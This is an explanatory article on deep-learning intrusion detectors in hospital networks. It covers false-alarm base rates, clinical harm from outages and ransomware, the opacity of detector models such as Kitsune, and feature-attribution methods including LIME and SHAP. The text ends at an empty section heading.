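# Explaining deep-learning intrusion detectors when their decisions can cut off clinical systems or data

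## What intrusion detectors do in a hospital network

An intrusion detector is software that watches network traffic or user activity and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In a hospital, it covers office computers, the electronic health record and the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT), which consists of networked medical devices, such as pumps, monitors and wearable sensors, and the systems that serve them. Alarms normally go to an analyst in a security operations centre, who investigates them and decides how to respond. Some hospitals also let software respond automatically.

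Medical equipment gives hospitals a particular reason to watch the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Sher Baig, head of the security company Cyber Salus, said that medical devices stay in the field for 15 to 20 years on legacy operating systems. Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, said that much of the equipment cannot run a security agent or take patches. A hospital that cannot install protection on an infusion pump can still examine the traffic to and from it.

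Researchers increasingly build these detectors from deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of adjustable numbers set by training on examples. *Trustworthy AI-Powered Intrusion Detection for the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Islam, Datta and Akhter, 2026) screened 5,127 records published since 2021 and kept 24 primary studies. Accuracy often exceeded 95 percent on benchmarks, the shared datasets researchers use to compare detectors, but few of the studies had evaluated a detector in real healthcare conditions. A deep-learning detector also usually outputs only a number, without a reason that a person can check. A hospital that acts on that number may lock a doctor out of a record or take a machine off the network.

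### Signatures, anomalies and flow records

The older detection method matches traffic against signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as a string of bytes that a particular worm sends. When a packet matches, the alarm identifies the signature, and an analyst can open it and compare it with the packet. The method misses attacks that nobody has described yet, and an attacker may get past an old signature by changing a few bytes.

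To build an anomaly detector, engineers record a period of normal network traffic and fit a model to it. The detector then raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from that model. A new attack can trigger an alarm, but so can a harmless change such as a new printer or a software update, because the model measures only how unfamiliar the traffic is.

Many deep-learning detectors fall between the two methods. Engineers train them on records already labelled as attack or benign, and the detectors learn whatever patterns separate the two. Like signature detection, this approach depends on examples of known attacks, but nobody has written the patterns down.

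Intrusion detectors usually take flow records as input. A flow consists of the packets that two addresses and ports exchange under one protocol, and monitoring software stores each flow as one record. The record holds both addresses, both port numbers (which hint at the service in use), the protocol, the start time, the duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction. Software often adds statistics such as the average packet size or the gaps between packets. Leaving out the content of the messages keeps patient data out of the detector and lets it work on encrypted traffic, but two flows with quite different purposes can produce almost identical records. Detectors that monitor people instead use access logs, which show who opened which patient's record, from where and at what hour.

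### From traffic to a score

Software turns each flow record into a list of numbers so that a neural network can process it. Three network designs are common in this field, and each handles the numbers differently.

A convolutional network slides small filters along the list, or over a grid of bytes from the first few packets. Each filter multiplies a few neighbouring values by learned weights and adds the products, giving a large number wherever a particular local pattern occurs. Later layers combine these numbers, and the last layer outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each label, such as "benign" or "denial of service".

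A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence, such as the successive flows from one device, one step at a time. At each step it updates a stored list of numbers, using learned multipliers called gates to set how much of the old list is kept and how much of the new input is added. A last layer computes the score from the final list, so the order of events affects the result.

An autoencoder does not need attack labels, because engineers train it only on normal traffic. It learns to compress each record into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original from that list. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, commonly the sum of squared differences Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² between the record x and its rebuilt version x̂. The autoencoder tends to be worse at rebuilding traffic unlike its training data, so such traffic scores high.

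With any design, someone has to choose the threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more ordinary work.

### What can follow an alarm

A detector's mildest response is a log entry, and the next is an alert on an analyst's screen. In active response, which goes further, a person or a program acts on an alarm, for example by blocking a flow, suspending an account or disconnecting a device. Blocking one flow ends one connection and leaves the machine working. A hospital can also limit a machine to a short list of permitted connections, or cut all its connections. The argument for acting automatically is speed, because an intruder who reaches one server at night may reach many more before an analyst reads the alert. Baig urged hospitals to use AI to detect and contain threats earlier. Demain added that "no model predicts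 what it cannot see" and that large parts of hospital networks are invisible to monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Two of these responses, access restriction and isolation, can hurt patients directly. Access restriction denies or suspends a person's access to data. Isolation fully or partly disconnects a device or system from the network.

When a detector wrongly triggers an access restriction, it can harm patients whose doctors or nurses can no longer open their records. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected accounts of what happens when records become unavailable, using 59 published studies and posts on Reddit. According to one study, if staff missed an allergy at admission, the ward was unlikely to pick it up later. On Reddit, a clinician described needing six hours to move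 a patient to comfort care and obtain morphine orders. Those outages came from attacks and affected whole hospitals. Suspending one account is less serious, since a colleague may be able to log in or the hospital may have an emergency route into the record, but at night there may be no colleague nearby.

If the detector misses a stolen account, the harm falls on the people whose data the thief takes. The same review describes attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States and leaked intimate photographs of cancer patients. It also covers the Vastaamo case in Finland, where a thief stole therapy notes and used them to blackmail patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide.

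Wrongly isolating equipment endangers the patients who depend on it and adds work for staff, who must replace the lost function by hand. Straw and colleagues cite work on intensive care units, where computers often calculate doses and determine how to adjust drugs, so downtime raises the risk of medication errors. These units also rely heavily on networked ventilators, monitors, infusion pumps and dialysis machines. A missed attack can affect far more people, including patients whose equipment never raised an alarm. Ransomware, for example, is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper on ransomware in US hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe an attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center that disabled its chemotherapy infusion technology.

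### A server that feeds infusion pumps

In a hypothetical hospital, a server sends infusion pumps their drug libraries, which contain the dose limits for each medicine, and passes orders and readings between the pumps and the electronic health record. One night the server installs a software update, and shortly afterwards it opens a connection to an internet address it has never contacted. The intrusion detector gives the connection a score of 0.95, and hospital policy allows isolation at that score.

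The manufacturer may have moved its support service to a new host, with the updated software now checking in there. Or an intruder may have tampered with the update, so that the server now reports to the intruder's machine. Both produce an outgoing, encrypted connection to an unfamiliar address with a modest number of bytes. The flow record may look the same in either case, and the analyst cannot tell from the score which one happened.

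Isolating the server would stop an intruder from using it to reach the pumps or the rest of the network, but it would also cut the pumps off from new orders and updated dose limits. The pumps in this example keep running the infusions already programmed into them, so the risk comes when a dose next changes and a nurse must enter and check it without the server's help. A partial isolation that blocks the internet but keeps the link to the pumps would avoid much of this risk, provided somebody configured that option in advance and the intruder has not already reached the pumps.

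### How many alarms are real

Whether the hospital should believe the alarm depends on something outside the flow record, namely how rare attacks are. Suppose the detector examines 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 of them are malicious. It detects 99 percent of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the benign ones. Both rates sound excellent. They give this daily count:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
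|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign flows | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All flows | about 1,099 | about 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,099 or so alarms, 99 are real, which is about 9 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

If the hospital isolated a system on every alarm, it would make roughly ten mistaken isolations for each one that stopped an attack. Staff could hardly review every alarm either, because at five minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 92 hours of work.

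Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all 100 malicious flows, that share would still be about 9 percent. The false-positive rate matters far more, because it applies to nearly a million benign flows. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one benign flow in 10,000, a tenth as many as it does now. If only 10 flows a day are malicious and the false-positive rate stays the same, the share of real alarms drops to about 1 percent.

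Accuracy, the share of all flows that a detector labels correctly, is a poor guide here. The detector in the example is right about 99.9 percent of the time, but a program that labelled every flow benign would be right 99.99 percent of the time and catch no attacks. Islam and colleagues report benchmark accuracies above 95 percent, but a hospital cannot work out from that figure alone how many of its alarms would be false.

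A flow can score 0.95 even though only 9 percent of alarms are real, because the score equals the probability of an attack only if the detector is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration holds for a particular mix of traffic. Suppose engineers calibrated the detector on a dataset in which half the flows were attacks. The starting odds there are even, and a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of an attack, so the evidence in the flow multiplies the odds by 19. In the hospital, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying by 19 gives roughly 1 to 526, a probability of about 0.2 percent. An average alarm in the table multiplies the odds by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), so if the detector was calibrated this way, the pump server's flow would be one of the weaker alarms of the day.

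This calculation leaves out details that matter in practice. A single intrusion usually produces many flows, and so does a single misread software update, so there are fewer separate incidents than flagged flows, for both real intrusions and false alarms. A hospital can also require a higher score for isolation than for an alert, and it can check facts the detector lacks, such as whether the maintenance schedule lists an update for last night. Both measures raise the odds that an action is justified. The odds needed to justify isolation depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

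### Recorded harm from security software and from attacks

Security software has interrupted patient care without any attack taking place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states that Merge Hemo "monitors, measures, and records physiologic data" from a patient during cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. On 8 February 2016, its monitor went black in the middle of a procedure (HIPAA Journal, 2016). According to the incident report quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, the computer had lost contact with the rest of the system, and the team waited about five minutes, with the patient sedated, while staff rebooted the application. Antivirus software was scanning the computer every hour, against the manufacturer's recommendation.

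*Antivirus scan disables medical device in middle of heart surgery*, in Becker's Hospital Review, makes clear that the report came from Merge Hemo's maker, although press accounts tend to present it as an FDA finding. According to Healthcare Dive, the maker blamed the customer's installation of the software, a conclusion it had an interest in reaching. The procedure was completed successfully and the patient was unharmed, although the delay could have caused harm. The case shows how a routine security setting can leave a clinical team without a monitor during heart surgery, but a single case can't establish how often that happens.

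The largest event of this kind came on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, whose software watches individual computers for signs of attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024), published the same day, reported that some hospitals saw little or no impact, while others had trouble with medical technology, communications and outside suppliers, and had to delay, divert or cancel some clinical procedures. Local emergency call centres also went down, which affected hospitals indirectly. This is an early account from the hospitals' own trade body and does not measure what happened to patients, but it shows that a fault in defensive software can disrupt clinical work at many hospitals at once.

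How much an outage matters depends partly on how long it lasts. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) describes a Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy security for European hospitals. Of these, 59 percent were confident that their hospitals could operate safely for 24 hours without access to core health records. The share fell to 32 percent for 48 hours and 14 percent for 72 hours. These figures reflect opinions, and only a quarter of respondents reported a full simulation of clinical downtime within the previous year.

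The evidence on missed attacks is stronger, because researchers have measured deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) combines data on ransomware attacks with claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. It is the published version of the working paper that recounts the Vermont attack. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38 percent.

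The working paper by McGlave and colleagues compared deaths among patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack with deaths among patients whose stays had begun in the previous five weeks and ended by that day. Patients in hospital on a given day are sicker on average than those who have already gone home, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals the attack had not touched, in the same state but a different referral region. They subtracted the second difference from the first, leaving the extra mortality at the attacked hospitals. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group.

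The appendix by Neprash and colleagues reports an absolute increase of 1.27 percentage points over a baseline of 3.74 percent with one comparison group, and 1.40 points over 3.64 percent with the other. The standard errors are about 0.44 and 0.45 points, so a 95 percent interval around the smaller estimate runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. It is fairly certain that the rate rose, but much less certain by how much. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the smaller estimate to 1.15 points and weakens its statistical support. The working paper also found no comparable rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, which leaves some doubt about how far the attacks shortened lives and how far they hastened deaths that were already close. Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

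An attack on one hospital can also affect its neighbours. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments next to a health system under a month-long attack. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose, as did the number of patients who left without being seen. The ransomware study by Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in mortality among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which the share of patients surviving with good brain function at neighbouring facilities fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent during an attack. The results may differ because delays in emergency care matter less to patients already admitted than to those still in an ambulance.

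Some attacks do less damage. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) calculated in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* that infected hospitals in England's National Health Service admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day during the 2017 ransomware outbreak, and that total activity across all hospital trusts did not differ significantly from the baseline. The ransomware figures also do not apply to a system isolated by mistake. Ransomware can disable records, imaging and laboratory systems together for days, whereas staff can reconnect a single isolated pump server once they recognise the mistake.

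A scheduled virus scan blacked out the Merge Hemo monitor, a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage, and criminals locked the hospitals in the ransomware studies out of their systems. None of these events resulted from a deep-learning detector's decision, so they provide no documented case of one wrongly cutting off clinical equipment or records. The review by Straw and colleagues included only studies of actual cyberattacks, so it would have excluded a case in which a hospital disconnected its own server after a false alarm.

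## Why a detector's reasons are hard to read

The analyst who receives the pump server's alarm sees a score of 0.95 but no explanation of what produced it. A detector is opaque when the people who must rely on it cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the software, and the same detector can be more opaque to an analyst than to the engineer who built it.

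### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguished three reasons why people cannot understand an algorithm. A company or government may keep it secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or its scale and form may prevent even experts with full access from understanding it.

In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) expect customers to have no access to the model inside a detector, because the vendor wants to keep its design confidential. A hospital could address this in its contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to let an outside examiner inspect the model.

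Some readers lack the technical knowledge to understand a detector's reasons. An analyst may know what a reconstruction error is, but the ward manager who has to approve a disconnection probably doesn't. Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* that whether an explanation is clear depends entirely on its audience. Training helps, and so does a colleague who can explain the reasons in plain terms.

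Some of the opacity comes from the model itself, and neither disclosure nor training removes it. Even if the vendor disclosed every weight and the hospital hired a specialist in neural networks, the specialist would have a long list of numbers but could not say why the pump server scored 0.95.

### Opacity is different from error and doubt

How easy a detector is to understand does not determine whether its decisions are right. The rule "raise an alarm whenever a server contacts a new address" is completely clear, but it gives a false alarm every time a manufacturer moves its support service to a new address.

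A model can also be unsafe to use in ways that its accuracy on past data doesn't reveal. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

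Opacity is also different from low confidence. The pump server's score is high, but the analyst still cannot see why. Even a calibrated score of 0.95 would not show what was unusual about this connection. A readable checklist could return "two of four warning signs present", which leaves plenty of doubt but shows where the doubt comes from.

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations of a model when its test score leaves out some of the real consequences of its decisions. A benchmark counts a false alarm on an office printer and one on a pump server as the same mistake, although a hospital would not treat them as equal. If trusting a model only meant being confident that it performs well, Lipton notes, a sufficiently accurate model would need no interpretation.

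### What happens between the packets and the score

Researchers still test explanation methods on Kitsune, an older detector that Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed to run on a simple router. For each packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about recent traffic. Small autoencoders each reconstruct one group of these statistics, and a final autoencoder turns their errors into a single score that doesn't show which statistics led to it.

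**A single weight doesn't show how much an input matters.** Consider one unit of a neural network with two inputs. Input b is 1 when the server sends an unusually large amount of data, and n is 1 when the destination is new; otherwise each is 0. The unit outputs max(0, b + n − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The weight on b is 1, but b has no effect unless n is also 1, so the weight doesn't measure the importance of large transfers. In a deep network, the outputs of many such units feed into further units. Neupane and colleagues attribute the opacity of these models to this nested, non-linear structure, which makes it hard to find the information in the data that influenced a decision.

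The weights also depend partly on chance, because Kitsune's training starts from random values. Two copies trained on the same traffic can end up with different weights and still raise much the same alarms. Lipton contrasts this with linear models, whose training provably reaches a unique solution.

**The inputs are often statistics rather than events.** One of Kitsune's inputs is the "radius" of a connection, √(σᵢ⁴ + σⱼ⁴), where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of packet size in the two directions. A colleague can tell an analyst whether the server installed an update last night, but not whether a connection's radius increased. Statistics also discard detail. Five packets of 100 bytes followed by five of 900 have the same ordinary mean and standard deviation as ten packets that alternate between the two sizes, even though different programs may have sent them.

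**The output depends on earlier traffic.** Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a SYN packet, which asks to open a connection. It may be an ordinary request, or one of millions that an attacker sends to overwhelm a server, and the packet alone does not settle which. Wei, Li and colleagues, in *XNIDS*, write the output of such a detector as

yₜ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ)

where xₜ is the current input and the others are the k inputs before it. The number of earlier inputs that matter varies with the attack, so an investigator doesn't know in advance how far back to look.

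Kitsune gives older packets less weight. After t seconds, a packet's original weight has been multiplied by 2^(−λt), where λ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight halves every second at λ = 1 and every 100 seconds at λ = 0.01. Kitsune uses both settings and three others at the same time. If it were monitoring the pump server, the burst of traffic during the software update could still be raising the score when the server opened its new connection. An analyst who examined only that connection would then miss part of the cause.

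**Header fields depend on one another.** The protocol named in a packet's header determines how to interpret the other fields. As Wei and colleagues note, a TCP flag has a meaning only if the packet uses TCP, and a packet cannot use both TCP and UDP, an alternative protocol. The question "would the score have been lower if this had been UDP?" therefore has no clear answer, because changing only the protocol field and leaving the TCP flags in place describes a packet that cannot exist. Related inputs also make it hard to tell how much each one contributed, even in simple models. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can make vaccination appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes age. Wei and colleagues designed their own explanation method to account for these dependencies and the influence of earlier traffic.

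**An anomaly score measures distance from normal.** Suppose one record differs from its rebuilt version by 0.6 in a single statistic, which gives a reconstruction error of 0.6² = 0.36, and another differs by 0.35 in each of three, which gives about 0.37. The scores are nearly equal even though the traffic was abnormal in different ways. The separate differences show which statistics were abnormal, but the cause can still be unclear. Mirsky and colleagues describe a surveillance camera whose packets suddenly arrive at less regular intervals, which may mean that an attacker is intercepting the video. An overloaded network switch could cause the same irregularity.

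Kitsune gives an investigator a starting point, because each small autoencoder has its own error, and a large error points to a particular group of statistics. But Kitsune groups statistics that rise and fall together during training, so a group may not match anything an analyst would recognise as one kind of behaviour.

### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) described a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and a finding that a network operator can act on. They argued that research on anomaly detection often stopped once a system could find unusual traffic, but operators need to know what it means. That depends partly on local policy, since a transfer that one site forbids may be routine at another.

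Wei and colleagues note that a deep-learning detector outputs a number or a short label, while the operator has to know, for example, which host or flow to act on. A label such as "denial of service" helps by suggesting what kind of attack to look for, but it may not identify the machine responsible.

For the pump server, an actionable finding might be that the update file lacks the manufacturer's digital signature and that a program it installed opened the new connection. The analyst could then block that connection, keep the link to the pumps and have someone examine the file. The score contains none of the finding, and the flow record lacks most of it. Even a perfect account of the detector's arithmetic could refer only to its inputs, such as the new address and the number of bytes sent, so removing the opacity would leave much of the semantic gap. An analyst can also close the gap without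 understanding the detector, by checking the signature on the update.

### Signatures, trees and a very small network

Lipton rejects the view that only neural networks are opaque, and distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each input and parameter may have an intuitive meaning, or experts may understand how the training method behaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models under the same three names, but it applies the last name to the calculation from input to output instead of to training.

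A set of 10,000 hand-written signatures is hard to grasp as a whole. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a person cannot work out a model's decision by thought alone when the model has a very large number of rules, even simple ones. But an analyst who wants to know why the set flagged the pump server needs to read only the signature that matched. Working out which attacks all 10,000 signatures together would miss is much harder. Lipton allows for this difference by separating the total size of a model from the work needed to follow one output.

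An ensemble of 1,000 decision trees is hard to read, even though each tree is just a series of yes-or-no tests. If each tree applies ten tests to a flow, the ensemble makes 10,000 comparisons and then combines the results. Perhaps 620 trees vote "attack" and 380 vote "benign", for many different reasons. An analyst could follow any one tree, but it would explain only one of the 1,000 votes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) groups random forests and boosted trees, two common kinds of tree ensemble, with deep neural networks as complex classifiers. Such an ensemble is opaque by the definition used here, even though it contains no neural network.

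A very small neural network may not be hard to read. Suppose its four inputs are whether the destination is new, whether the maintenance schedule lists an update, the hour (in ten bands) and the amount of data sent (in ten bands). With three units in the middle layer, the network has 19 adjustable numbers, so a person could do the calculation by hand. The inputs have only 2 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 400 possible combinations, so the hospital could also print every score in a table and see how each input changes the score.

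The small network is readable only because its inputs are plain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that people can explain a model part by part only if every input is readily interpretable. If the engineers replaced the four inputs with four of Kitsune's statistics, the arithmetic would be just as short, but the analyst would again have to work out what a change in radius means.

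### Interpreting, validating and auditing

People need a detector's reasons for three tasks, which different people carry out. Interpreting an alarm means working out, usually within minutes, why the detector raised it and what to do. Validation means showing, before and during deployment, that the detector works for the right reasons at that site. Auditing means reconstructing and judging a particular decision afterwards. Much of this work falls to analysts, since Neupane and colleagues list escalation, mitigation and forensic analysis among analysts' purposes in studying alerts.

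Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, distinguish a designer, who checks that a model relies on relevant features, from an analyst, who uses an explanation to judge an alert. In their example of relevant features, an attacker runs a port scan, trying many ports to find a way in. A designer would want the model to pick out many short connections with few successful logins, because that is how a port scan looks to an expert.

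The pump server shows how any one of these tasks can fail while the other two succeed.

Suppose a detector gives a server a score of 0.95 at two in the morning, and the analyst can't tell why. Before installing the detector, engineers spent weeks staging attacks on a copy of the server, changing one condition at a time, and confirmed that the detector responded to the attacks and ignored ordinary updates. The software also saves everything needed to repeat a calculation. Neither the tests nor the saved data helps the analyst at the time, who sees only the score and isolates the server because the policy allows it. Investigators later rerun the saved data, find that an unusual pattern of outgoing traffic produced the score, and judge the isolation reasonable.

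In another version, validation fails. The screen correctly shows that the score is high because the server has never contacted this address before. The analyst calls the manufacturer, learns that the support service has moved and leaves the server connected. The records are complete and would pass an audit. But nobody has tested the detector on an intruder who sends data through an address the server already uses. If every attack in the training data involved a new address, the detector may have learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the attack. It would then miss that intruder. The explanation of this one alarm was correct, but it gave the analyst no reason to suspect a shortcut.

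Finally, an audit can fail even when the detector has passed its tests and the analyst understands the alarm. Suppose the analyst isolates the server for a good reason. The next morning a nurse working without the server's limits enters a wrong dose, and the hospital opens an inquiry. If the detector works like Kitsune, it has logged an alert with details of the packet but discarded the packet itself and the 115 statistics behind the score. Mirsky and colleagues chose this design because a router has little memory. A saved copy of the packet would not be enough, since the score also depended on earlier traffic. If the vendor has since replaced the model without keeping the old one, retraining from new random weights may not reproduce it. The inquiry would have to rely on the analyst's memory of what was on the screen.

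## Scoring which inputs produced an alarm

An analyst can run a second program on the detector to find out what produced the pump server's score of 0.95. This program produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method generates afterward. The usual form is a feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to one output.

Suppose the detector has only three inputs. A is the rate at which the server opens connections, B is whether the destination is new, and C is the average packet size. On the night of the alarm all three are unusual. To see how much each one matters, the program replaces some of them with values from an ordinary night and runs the detector again. Three inputs give eight combinations:

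| Unusual values kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

A high connection rate alone raises the score by 0.20 and a new destination alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.80. Most of the increase therefore comes from the combination. An attribution method has to divide this joint effect between the two inputs, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so.

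### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of a record and runs the detector on each. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model is a surrogate model, a simple, readable model trained to imitate a complex one. Its coefficients are the attributions.

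The fit minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

where f(z) is the detector's score for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which original values the copy kept. The linear model g predicts the score from that list. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original record and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. LIME also caps the number of inputs in the linear model, so that the reader gets a short list.

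With three inputs, the program can use all eight combinations. If σ, a setting in the explanation software, makes each replaced value halve a copy's weight, the coefficients are about 0.589 for A, 0.456 for B and 0.056 for C. The linear model then predicts 0.876 for the actual record, while the detector gave 0.95. Changing only σ, so that each replaced value cuts the weight to a tenth, raises the coefficients to 0.741, 0.596 and 0.087 for the same detector and alarm.

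Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) partly disputes this, arguing that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the record, there may be no linear explanation that is faithful to what the model relied on. They suggested showing users an estimate of how well the linear model fits.

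LIME needs only the detector's outputs, so a hospital can use it on a vendor's closed product if the hospital can submit altered records. The time an explanation takes depends on the model. In the 2016 tests, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

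LIME can also expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can see that a word from a message header has nothing to do with religion, but an analyst has no such common knowledge for judging whether a detector should rely on the "radius" of a connection.

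### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the rise in the score. The program starts from the ordinary record, restores the unusual values one at a time and measures how much each one raises the score. The amount each value adds depends on the order in which the values are restored, so the program averages it over all possible orders.

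| Order of restoring | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| C, A, B | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.492 | 0.367 | 0.042 |

The general formula gives the same averages without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

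Here M is the number of inputs, v is the detector's score, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. For A, the sum is 0.20/3 + 0.70/6 + 0.25/6 + 0.80/3, or about 0.492. The three attributions add up to 0.90, the difference between the alarm's score of 0.95 and the ordinary score of 0.05. Because they divide up the detector's score, 0.492 does not mean that the connection rate made an attack 49 percentage points more likely. That reading would require a calibrated detector.

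**The attributions depend on the baseline.** Those above compare the alarm with an ordinary night. If the analyst instead compares it with a night when the server installs an update, and a high connection rate is normal, the starting score is 0.25. A then gets nothing, B gets 0.625 and C gets 0.075, for a total of 0.70. If the comparison is with a server that contacts new addresses every day, the starting score is 0.15, and A gets 0.75, B gets nothing and C gets 0.05.

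The most important input is the connection rate in one comparison and the destination in another, and all of these figures are correct. The pump server did install an update that night, so the analyst would probably learn most from the comparison that ranks the destination highest. A display that shows only "connection rate: 0.49" omits the baseline used for the comparison.

### SHAP and the problem of missing inputs

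Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method on Shapley values and called it SHAP. They pointed out that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each input that is present. Among explanations of this form, they showed, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The numbers and the starting value add up to the model's output.
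- An input that is missing gets zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual weights break the first or third condition. The prediction of 0.876 breaks the first. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. For three inputs, Kernel SHAP weights the six intermediate combinations equally and forces the linear model to match the scores of 0.05 and 0.95 exactly.

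The proof assumes a particular definition of a "missing" input. A detector needs a value in every field, so the software has to replace the missing input with some value, and mathematics alone does not determine which one.

In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the software averages the model's output over the likely values of the missing inputs, given the known ones. That requires knowing how all the inputs vary together. The usual approximation treats the inputs as independent and draws the missing values without regard to the rest. Drawing a flow's packet count and byte count separately, for example, can produce a record of ten packets carrying a million bytes, although a packet on a standard Ethernet network can hold at most 1,500 bytes. The detector was not trained on such records, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the attribution.

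Accounting for the dependence between inputs, however, can assign part of the score to an input the detector ignores. Suppose a detector uses only the packet count, coded as high or low, and the byte count is always at the same level. Both levels are equally common, and the score is 1 for high and 0 for low. When the counts are high, the score rises from its average of 0.5 to 1. Either count is enough to predict the score, so SHAP's original definition splits this rise equally and assigns 0.25 to the byte count. That may be acceptable to an analyst tracing the attack, because both counts describe the same traffic, but it would mislead an engineer checking which inputs the detector uses.

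Computing time is the other reason for approximating. The number of combinations doubles with each input, and a record with 45 inputs has about 35 trillion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Kernel SHAP tries only a sample of combinations and needs no access to the model's internals. Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks, needs that access because it passes contributions backwards through the layers.

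### Integrated gradients

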